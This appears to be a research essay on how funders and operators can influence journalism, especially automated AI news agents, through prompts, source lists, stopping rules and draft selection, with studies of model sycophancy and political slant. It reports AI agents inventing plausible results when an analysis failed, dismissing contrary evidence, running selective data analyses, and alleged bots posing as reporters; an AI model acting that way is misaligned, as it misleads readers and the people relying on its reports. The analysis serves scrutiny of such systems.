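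MediaShift's *As grants and gifts boom, American Press Institute report tackles the ethics* (2016) describes two cruder cases. The public broadcaster WNET returned a $3.5 million documentary grant in 2014 because the donor had a connection to the film's subject. The Lens, a nonprofit investigative site in New Orleans, lost its free office space at Loyola University soon after it criticised the university's president, which some people saw as retribution. If the university was punishing The Lens, it acted too late to stop the story, but it would have shown the next tenant the risk of criticising the university. A survey in NORC's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023) found that newsrooms still needed more written policies on donor disclosure and conflicts of interest.

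### The dispute over money for AI reporting

A current argument about who pays for reporting on AI raises all of these questions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, trains and pays reporters and places them at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Guardian*. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027. The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, and $250,000 for NPR's "Power and Influence" desk (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell's own money comes mainly from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to the AI safety movement, whose members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The foundation gave $23.1 million of the $26.0 million Tarbell has received, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public grants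 database. A single large donor can make conflicts "especially problematic", according to NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors*.

The argument became public after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and had given money to Tarbell. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, for Semafor, that OpenAI complained privately to NBC and that NBC added a disclosure. The complaint was about who had paid the reporter, and Tani mentions no factual error. OpenAI was right that NBC's first version failed the disclosure test, but nobody has produced evidence that Tarbell or the institute proposed the story.

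Critics charge more broadly that AI safety donors are paying for coverage that spreads their concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* bases this charge on a review of articles by the 2025 fellows. The conservative outlet found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, along with chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres. It did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who write about the same topics, so its review cannot show that Tarbell's money affected the coverage. It also acknowledged that some fellows had written positive stories about AI.

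A better version of the charge concerns Tarbell's choice of fellows. In a comment on Tani's article, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes argues that Tarbell has already exercised its influence by selecting them, whatever firewall exists afterwards. The timetable in Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* partly supports him, since Tarbell interviews applicants before the newsrooms do, and the successful ones take its course on AI and journalism before they start work.

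Tarbell told the Examiner's readers, through its website, that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment." But its idea of understanding AI is not entirely neutral. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center said newsrooms cover AI with too little urgency partly because journalists are sceptical about transformative AI and its risks, and it attributed that scepticism largely to a failure to engage with the evidence. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. The appeal also named Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, as an example of industry influence that investigations could highlight. The appeal was on a public page, so the mission is declared, but it is the funder's mission, and a reader of NBC or *Time* would probably never see that page.

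Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, answers that one firewall separates the donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. He told Tani that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Coefficient Giving said it has no involvement in coverage decisions. Kevin Roose, who now co-hosts *Machine Gods*, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with his co-host Casey Newton's publication, Platformer. These people have first-hand or nearly first-hand knowledge of the arrangements, but most also have a stake in defending them.

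The fellows' published work offers some independent support. Tani found that fellows had written stories favourable to AI and others critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic is stronger evidence because Coefficient Giving has ties to that company. Tani still thought that editors should think twice before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

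Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 but only asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Its own publication, Transformer, goes further. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and states the core belief behind its coverage, that transformative AI may be near and may pose risks to society as a whole. Transformer also promises to disclose the relationship in stories about its funders and to seek a response from anyone it criticises. Readers can check its articles to see whether it keeps those two promises, but they have to trust its further promise that funders play no part in choosing stories.

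Journalists also get money from other funders. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products, to an AI fellowship programme for local newsrooms, and is the only funder of this round. The Pulitzer Center, which gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each, objects both to technology companies' grants and to the fears that drive many of Tarbell's donors. Its article *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses the industry of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "extinction narratives". Reporters can therefore find funders with quite different opinions, which probably limits any one funder's effect on AI coverage as a whole, but doesn't help someone reading a single article that doesn't name its funder.

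### The Omidyar Network residencies

The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, supports freelance journalists directly. Omidyar Network (2026) announced nine reporters for a six-month residency and promised them "full editorial control and discretion over their work." Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* set the pay at $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. Residents were to publish about one piece a month and check in roughly twice a month. Applicants had to describe the stories they hoped to cover in as much detail as possible, and the network gave priority to subjects such as market concentration and worker power. The funder can therefore influence the agenda when it compares proposals but, by its own account, has no say afterwards.

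Omidyar Network also owns shares in Anthropic, an AI company. It committed $1.5 million to buy them in 2024, alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The article also states that Omidyar and Ford had sponsored some of ImpactAlpha's projects, which is the kind of disclosure the test requires. Omidyar Network (2024) publicly announced the investment as support for safe and responsible AI.

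This became an issue in November 2026, when *The New York Times* published an opinion article by Jasmine Sun, a resident from the 2026 group, about what Anthropic's employees believe. The paper had just hired Sun as an opinion writer, and Anthropic was about to go public. The article did not mention the residency. The American site ZeroHedge pointed out the omission, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a summary on the Chinese portal Phoenix, valued the network's Anthropic shares at more than $55 million when trading opened. Omidyar Network repeated that its residents have full editorial control. Crosson replied that Tarbell had not funded the article. It had supported Sun's August story about data centres, which disclosed the grant.

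There is a fairly strong case for a line of disclosure, because Sun's headline refers to a year of conversations with Anthropic staff, which would have included the residency, and the funder owned shares in the company. But this was not concealment. In January, Omidyar Network had publicly named Sun and the subject, the communities and values behind the AI industry. 凤凰网 also states in its summary that there is no direct evidence of investors interfering with the article. The funder's interests conflict, since its shares gain from good news about Anthropic while its residency programme was set up to scrutinise the power of AI companies.

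On the public evidence, Tarbell and Omidyar Network are funders with an interest. Nobody has shown that they or their donors ordered, killed or altered a story. Both do influence who gets paid to report on AI and on which subjects, and the recall study is a reason to think grantees might treat a funder more gently without being asked. Comparing the same reporters' work before, during and after a grant would be a start towards measuring this. The allegation against the people behind Acutus, an automated site discussed in a later section, is far more serious. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, accuses them of using AI bots that posed as reporters to gather damaging information about the industry's critics.

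### The argument from the missing staff

Tarbell needs about a year to select and train a reporter and place that person in a newsroom, and the reporter is then free to disagree with it. The operator of an automated publication can give its agents a new priority in a minute. This contrast lies behind the argument that automation makes a funder's control easier:

1. A funder who wants a directed search needs somebody, or some system, to carry it out.
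2. In a human newsroom, reporters and editors carry it out. They learn at least part of what the funder wants, and some may refuse, resign or leak.
3. The risk of this deters some funders and exposes others.
4. At an automated publication, software carries out the search, and perhaps only one person knows the instruction.
5. The software does not refuse or expose such work often enough to replace the staff.
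6. No other check makes up for the loss.

If all six are true, a funder can direct an automated publication more easily, and with less risk of exposure, than a human newsroom.

A case from Las Vegas illustrates the second premise and its limits. In November 2015, managers at the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* ordered three reporters to drop their work and watch three local judges in court for two weeks. One of the judges was hearing a lawsuit involving the casino owner Sheldon Adelson. In December, a company that would not name its backers bought the newspaper. The paper's own reporters discovered and reported that the buyer was Adelson's family, then published an account of the strange assignment. They did not establish who had wanted the judges watched. An automated publication would have no such reporters, and its agents could have read the court records without anyone wondering why. Yet the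 three reporters carried out the assignment, and the story came out only afterwards.

Critics can therefore object that human newsrooms also comply. Sinclair's stations moved to the right while employing journalists, and newspapers played down their advertisers' recalls without any mass resignation. Nieman Lab noted that journalists are often highly sceptical of foundation funding, at least when speaking anonymously, which suggests that many keep their doubts to themselves. Journalists who refuse or leak are much more likely to become known than those who go along, so famous cases of resistance exaggerate how well staff protect a newsroom. The third premise is the least certain of the six. The evidence of deterrence would be commissions that funders never attempted, and nobody has a count of those.

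Still, human staff comply more slowly and less completely than the objection implies. A reporter can work without enthusiasm, leave out the worst insinuation or tell a friend. A proprietor who wants willing staff may have to replace people over months, and those who leave can talk.

The fourth premise fits RuntimeWire, where one man controls the settings, and would fit equally well if he were taking orders from somebody else. It fits Daily News less well, because most of its titles have a human editor who might notice a strange run of stories, though perhaps not a change to the company's shared source list. If an outlet has engineers, contractors or accountants, they can leak too. How far the fifth premise holds depends on whether models refuse, which a later section discusses.

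The best reply to the sixth premise is that software leaves records. A newspaper owner can convey a wish over lunch, but an agent needs written instructions, and a system can keep every version of its prompt, every search and every story it rejected. An investigator who obtained these logs from the *Coastal Inquirer* could see which day the agents began looking for damaging material about Birch, which would be better evidence than most newsroom leaks provide. But the operator decides whether to keep the logs and who can read them. The instruction also doesn't have to mention Alder. "Give priority to north shore safety problems" would look like an ordinary editorial decision, and the investigator would need the contract or the bank records to find out who had paid for it.

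## How an instruction changes what an AI system looks for and finds

The operator of the *Coastal Inquirer*, the imaginary site that Alder secretly pays to hurt Birch, doesn't have to dictate any articles. An instruction such as "investigate Birch's safety failings" can affect every later stage of the agents' work, because each stage starts from what the previous one passed on. A fairer outlet might tell the same agents to "compare the safety records of all ferry lines". The difference between the two instructions could show up in seven places:

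1. The target: the *Inquirer*'s agents open Birch's records and nobody else's.
2. The queries: they search for "Birch ferry injury lawsuit" rather than "ferry inspection results", and a search for lawsuits returns lawsuits.
3. The sources: the operator can allow the website of a law firm that sues ferry companies and leave out the inspectors' database.
4. The hypothesis: the word "failings" assumes that Birch has failed, so an early repair looks like proof of a fault rather than of caution.
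5. The evidence threshold: one anonymous complaint may be enough for a story, or the agents may need two signed documents.
6. The stopping point: "continue until you have five findings" will produce five findings about almost any company with enough records, while "read 20 records per company" may produce none.
7. The choice of draft: an operator who dislikes a draft can run the system again and publish whichever version suits him.

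Researchers have directly tested how instructions affect queries, sources and assumed hypotheses, mostly in laboratory settings. Agents told to investigate Birch will open Birch's records, and this needs no experiment to confirm. The closest experiments on the evidence threshold and the choice of draft used agents that analyse data, so applying their results to news takes some inference. The importance of the stopping point follows mainly from arithmetic. None of the experiments described below had agents investigate a real company for publication.

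A simulation from August 2026 suggests that an operator may need to specify little to steer AI agents. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes IO Factory, an influence campaign that AI agents ran on a simulated social network. People set the aim, the direction of change and the limits, and the agents chose the individual actions. The simulated users' attitudes moved in the intended direction, but this is poor evidence of how far real people's attitudes would move.

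### Questions that assume their answer

Confirmation bias in people is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A language model can show a similar pattern without having beliefs. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) defines the model's version as a tendency to fit answers to the assumptions and cues in a prompt at the expense of more balanced answers. This tendency is closely related to sycophancy, where models tend to agree with their users.

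An assumption in a prompt can influence a model even if it isn't presented as anyone's opinion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), asserting an answer in the prompt often moved models towards it when they would otherwise have rejected it, whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's belief. Disabling a tiny set of the weights behind this behaviour reduced it, but also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Developers may therefore struggle to remove the weakness without losing a useful ability.

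Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether an assumption changes what a search agent finds. They wrote small collections of fictional documents, in which a balanced set supported either the right answer to a question or a wrong one. An agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total before answering. In one version, the user said they believed the wrong answer but were unsure, and asked the agent to check.

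That hint cut accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results, by between 15.2 and 43.5 percentage points. The models went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the most accuracy, and the share of its runs in which a search returned any document contradicting the hint fell by 55.5 points. Qwen3-Next's searches still usually returned such documents, but the agent opened them much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened them about as often as without the hint but still gave more wrong answers. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

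This is the best direct evidence that a few words can change an agent's queries. The search tool matched keywords, so queries that repeated the suggested name returned more documents about it. Luna repeated the name more often after the hint, but the experiment can't show whether it preferred evidence that supported the hint or was simply repeating a word. The distinction would matter little to Birch, since an agent that keeps searching for "Birch failings" will collect failings either way. The size of the effect may be different in a newsroom, because the hint came from a user rather than a system prompt and the typical document was only 17 or 18 words long.

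Commercial research tools have shown a similar weakness on the open web. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them in August 2025 on 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. It counted an answer as one-sided if the answer lacked either statements for the position or statements against it. Among the "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite phrasings of the same debate, which suggests that it was following the question's wording. But the audit reported no rate for neutrally worded questions, so its results don't show how much of the one-sidedness came from the leading wording. Newer versions of these tools may also do better.

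Agents can narrow a search even without an outside hint. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on an adapted version of a 1960 psychology experiment in which people try to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. If the rule is any three rising numbers, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits both. Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. All eleven models tested more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Prompts encouraging them to consider the opposite raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

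An honest operator can use instructions to make a search fairer, but the results vary by model. Xiao and Yu told agents that had received the wrong hint to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. A test of what an outlet's agents find is therefore stronger evidence of fairness than the outlet's statement that it tells them to look at both sides.

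### Instructions that never mention a side

An operator can produce the same result without a loaded word like "failings". Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked agents running on six models about the 2026 American midterm elections. All 3,000 trials used the same search results and varied only a short note about the user. When the note included a preference for a particular publisher, the agents were 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among their first three sources.

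Another of Hagar's notes said the reader distrusted mainstream media but named no party. It moved citations to the right and made agents 6.3 points more likely to cite sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims. These notes described readers, but an operator's system prompt also reaches the model as text alongside the question, so an instruction such as "Prefer independent outlets to the mainstream press" might have a similar effect.

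*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) found that a user's political profile did not change the mix of sources that AI search engines cited. This null result doesn't rule out a political effect on which sources were cited, because the study grouped sources by how hard it is for outsiders to place content in them. A left-wing and a right-wing newspaper could fall into the same group, so a shift from one to the other would not show.

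The operator also chooses the search system. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce different sources, summaries and wording depending on the system. A source list can also bring in preferences that the operator never wrote. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models and found that several consistently favoured some outlets' names even when the stories were equivalent.

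Even the order of search results can redirect an investigation. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026; a separate team from Xiao and Yu) ran a public research agent on 36 debate questions in paired runs. Both runs in a pair started identically and drew on the same documents, but one search tool ranked supporting documents higher and the other ranked opposing documents higher. By the fourth search, the agents were using different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had opened a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. After two searches, the average stance of the evidence they had read differed by 0.58 on a scale from −1 (wholly opposing) to +1 (wholly supporting). Every citation in the resulting reports could still be accurate, because each report would describe the documents its agent had opened.

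Xiao and Yu also found that nine of ten models adopted a wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points, when a document containing it appeared at the top of the first results page, ahead of one with the right answer. This order effect almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full at once. Agents that search for themselves may therefore be easier to steer this way than models that read a complete file.

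A record of past work can also make an agent less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier searches along a dead end. Qwen3-Next then switched to a more productive line of inquiry in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. The effect was much smaller or absent in the other models. An operator who deletes the word "Birch" from a prompt but keeps the agents' old notes might not fully reset the investigation.

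Rules about evidence can also steer agents toward a particular target. Suppose two more ferry companies, Cedar and Elm, behave equally well, but Cedar's regulator puts every inspection report and complaint online, while Elm's releases them only on request. An operator tells the agents to use "official online records only", which sounds like a rule about accuracy. They find 200 records on Cedar and 20 on Elm. A scoring rule that gives a story ten points for each official document behind it would widen the gap, because Cedar's problems would reach the pass mark more easily.

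An order to investigate Cedar would produce much the same list of stories, but it would look far worse in a leaked prompt. The operator might also have chosen both rules in good faith. Hagar's experiment is evidence that a preference about sources changes what agents cite. None of these experiments tested a scoring rule, so its effect is inferred from how such a rule works.

### What extra searching does to a clean record

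The difference between 200 records and 20 is enough to make Cedar look worse than Elm. Suppose each record has a 2% chance of containing something that looks damaging, such as a complaint with an alarming phrase or a repair with no recorded explanation. The chance that *n* records all contain nothing of the kind is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of at least one find is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Records searched | Average number of finds | Chance of at least one find |
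|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |

The agents will almost certainly find something about Cedar and probably nothing about Elm. There is a 66% chance that they find something only about Cedar, and less than a 1% chance that they find something only about Elm. A reader who sees four troubling stories about Cedar and none about Elm would reasonably conclude that Cedar is worse, although the rate is 2% for both.

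The evidence threshold changes *p*, and the stopping point changes *n*. If the operator accepts weaker evidence and *p* rises from 2% to 5%, the chance of finding something in Elm's 20 records rises from 33% to 64%. At the original threshold, an agent that keeps reading until it finds something will need 50 records on average. Its find is then almost no evidence about the company, because the agent would have kept reading until it had one.

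The formula assumes that the records are independent, but real records often are not. Suppose Cedar's 200 records describe only 40 incidents, with five records per incident, and the five either all look damaging or all look harmless. The chance of finding at least one record that looks damaging then falls to 55%. The general point still holds, but someone checking an outlet should count incidents as well as documents.

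Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A common test for whether a drug works has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the drug does nothing. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs this way has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a 0.25% threshold instead of 5%, which brings the overall risk to just under 5%.

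An outlet could apply the same idea to Cedar. Having read ten times as many records, it would need a threshold that an innocent record meets 0.2% of the time, instead of 2%, to keep the chance of a find at 33%. Or it could publish the number of records it searched, so readers could compare four finds in 200 with none in 20.

The analogy with drug trials is limited because the complaint about Cedar, unlike a false alarm in a trial, may be accurate and worth reporting. If the agents find proof that Cedar faked an inspection, it doesn't matter that they read 200 records to find it. Search effort mainly distorts comparisons between companies and the overall impression that many minor findings create.

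Agents make this problem worse because extra searching takes them little time. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes people who used an AI agent to analyse tests of different product versions. Some asked it to find any seven-day period in which the result was statistically significant, or to look for valid reasons to remove a date that was spoiling the result. These requests occasionally worked. A human analyst might do the same, but it would take them an afternoon.

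### Choosing among many results

An agent analyzing data can try many approaches and report only one. Even with a fixed question and dataset, an analyst has to decide what to measure, which cases to exclude and which method to use. Statisticians call these choices a "garden of forking paths" because they can be combined in thousands of defensible ways that can lead to different conclusions.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents identical data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents differed only in a short paragraph of the system prompt, which stated a belief. The prompt told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not specify a result to reach. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

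In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as they tried different measures and methods, and the gap widened again when they chose a final analysis. On immigration, the gap reached 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes.

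In the logs, two agents got similar results, in which immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt recorded this as a consistent finding. The agent with the pro-immigration prompt suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and tried another method. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent demanded more of evidence that disagreed with its prompt. An agent investigating Birch might similarly accept a complaint at once but look for reasons to doubt a favorable inspection.

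Reviewers mostly missed the problem. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they checked. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an operator could get 20 competently argued reports for less than $35 and publish the most useful.

Other experiments found that stating a belief alone has less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets with five versions of the prompt, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that explicitly encouraged the agent to look for a supportive result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with explicit encouragement than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. Calling it plausible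 rather than implausible made a modest difference. The most forceful prompt also produced more detectable flaws, since an AI auditor rejected 57% of its runs, compared with 23% under the neutral prompt.

The two studies may differ because Miao and colleagues required each agent to try 100 models and pick one, which gave a mild preference many chances to affect the result. If so, an operator who wants a discreet slant would do better with a mild prompt and a long search than with a blatant order. Neither experiment tested this directly.

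Agents also resist steering better when the task leaves them little choice. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents reran the published code behind existing studies. Prompts that pushed them to confirm the original results did not lower overall accuracy, which rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for OpenAI's Codex. But when an analysis could not be completed, both agents dropped their correct assessment under pressure and invented plausible results using numbers from the paper. Investigative reporting involves far more choices than rerunning code, so the overall accuracy figures are only weak evidence that agents would resist steering there.

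An agent can also discard inconvenient evidence that it has already noticed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model scored above 85% on data the agent had generated. The agent noted in its log that the data might be unrealistically hard, then dismissed this possibility with irrelevant arguments. An earlier version of the test, with a stronger signal, had produced a score of 100%.

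If one draft in ten would suit a news operator, generating ten drafts gives a 65% chance of at least one that does. The arithmetic is the same as for records, though no experiment described here measured what happens when an operator keeps regenerating a draft. Readers see only the published version, but someone with access to the system could run it again to see how typical that version was. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) does this for data analysis, replaying an agent on parts of its dataset to estimate how readily it selects favourable results. It also finds that an agent's own caution about selective reporting is no substitute for such a check.

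Evidence that agents stop at convenient moments is much weaker. Xiao and colleagues compared agents that decided when to stop, which they did after about five rounds on average, with agents that always ran for ten. When the team repeated the experiment, the effect of stopping on the evidence agents read was barely consistent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability. The effect of choosing which documents to open scored about 0.68. An operator can still bias a search by setting a biased stopping rule, as the ferry example shows, but the experiment gives little reason to think that agents reliably bias their searches this way on their own.

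### How far the wording can move

After choosing the facts, an operator can still ask for a slant in the writing. Kennedy and colleagues tested models that were poor at detecting slant, and also had them summarise 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) each. Different prompts asked for a faithful summary or one from the left, the centre or the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label matched the prompt.

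| Model | Asked for left | Asked for centre | Asked for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4 | 93.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

Steering the political slant of summaries worked well with some models and hardly at all with others, and every model was easier to push left than right. When a model missed its target, its summary was usually centrist and rarely the opposite of what the prompt requested. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to fall back on cautious, centrist language.

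Some of this pull towards the centre may come from the judge. Gemini 3 Pro used the "centre" label too often when it classified ordinary articles, so it may have missed mild slants in the summaries. The same error would inflate the high scores for centrist prompts. The models are also no longer the newest, and an operator can choose one that follows the instruction.

A political role in the system prompt can also change the opinions a model expresses. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that such roles substantially changed a model's baseline stance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found shifts across ten models, ten topics and three countries when prompts changed politically loaded terms, included a slanted premise or stated the user's ideology. An operator could therefore influence an article's wording by supplying a glossary, for instance one that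 replaces "estate tax" with "death tax".

If the agents had collected only complaints, switching to centrist wording would do little to help Birch, just as removing loaded words did not help the battery maker.

An operator can also build a slant into the model itself. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected articles, so that they rewrite news to be more engaging while keeping an outlet's existing stance. It also shows how to produce left-leaning versions and notes that a firm could use the method for right-leaning ones. An operator using such a model wouldn't need to ask for a slant in the system prompt, so someone who obtained the prompt might find nothing wrong with it.

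## What the AI model contributes: its own leanings and its readiness to obey

An article that treats Birch unfairly may do so because the operator ordered it, because the model's training left it with a leaning, or because the documents the agents read were already hostile to the company. An operator accused of bias has good reason to blame the model or the documents, since the slant would then be unintentional. Judging that defence requires knowing how far today's models lean without being told to, and whether they would refuse an order to look for damaging material on only one side.

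### Three origins of the same sentence

The operator gives orders as text, such as a line in the system prompt or a rule for scoring drafts. An order affects articles only while it is in place, and the operator can remove it in a minute.

A leaning from training is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so it is present under every system prompt. It can arise at two stages. A model first learns to predict text, and if most of the ferry articles in that text are about accidents, it will tend to bring up accidents when it writes about ferries. The developer then rewards some answers over others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one way of doing this, called character training. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to give the company's Claude models chosen traits, such as answering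 political questions without sounding either conservative or liberal. A developer with other aims could reward other traits, and an operator who rents the model would have no direct way to see them.

Source material can slant coverage even if the prompt is neutral and the model has no leaning. If the first search results for Birch are pages by a law firm suing the company, the agents will read mostly about lawsuits. Outsiders can exploit this by writing websites meant to influence chatbots.

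These causes also combine. Khan and colleagues found that several models favour certain outlets' names, so training can affect which material an agent relies on. The operator also chooses the model, and could get a slant without writing an order by picking a model that already has it.

Suppose the *Coastal Inquirer* writes that Birch "has struggled for years to keep its passengers safe". That sentence is evidence of an order only as far as an order makes it more likely. If it would appear in 60% of articles written under a hostile prompt, and in 50% of articles written from the law firm's pages under a neutral prompt, it multiplies the odds of an order by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A reader who thought an order 50% likely should now think it about 55% likely. Ten such articles would multiply the odds by 1.2^10, or about 6, if they were independent. But they would share one model and one source list,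 so ten may be little more evidence than one.

To separate the causes of bias, an investigator has to change one and hold the others fixed, for example by giving the same prompt and documents to a different model. This usually requires access to the system. Readers can identify the cause from the text alone only in unusual cases, such as when one subject keeps turning up in articles about something else.

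### How far models lean by default

Most measurements of models' leanings concern American party politics, where developers also face the most pressure. When Anthropic published its test in November 2025, the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 unnamed AI models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the 180,126 judgements showed that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18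 of the 30 questions.

These ratings measure perceived slant, and readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Westwood and his co-authors reduced this problem by choosing topics that are mainly about values. The Democrats' ratings are also fairly persuasive, because people have little motive to complain that a machine agrees with them too much. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. An operator can therefore easily override some of the default leaning, or leave it in place by doing nothing.

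*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports OpenAI's tests of its own models. The company wrote questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1, adding points for faults such as dismissing the user's view, stating political opinions as its own and covering only one side. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

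OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it is weak evidence about a site that covers politics all day. The test also left out web search, which newsroom agents depend on. OpenAI's definition of one-sided coverage excludes cases where the user asked for one side, so if an operator ordered a hit piece, its one-sidedness would not count as bias.

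Anthropic's test compares how a model responds to 1,350 pairs of opposite requests on the same topic, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores low on even-handedness. Wilde and colleagues' NewsBench, described earlier, applies experts' rules to individual answers, with web search available. If an answer fails, NewsBench applies a second set of rules to determine which way it leans.

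| Developer | Even-handedness, Anthropic (2025) | Neutrality, Wilde and colleagues (2026) | Clear leans among the neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 4.9 left for each right |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 70.1% (Grok 4.3) | 4.2 right for each left |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 12.7 left for each right |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 74.8% (GPT-5.5) | 15.5 left for each right |
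| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested | Not tested |

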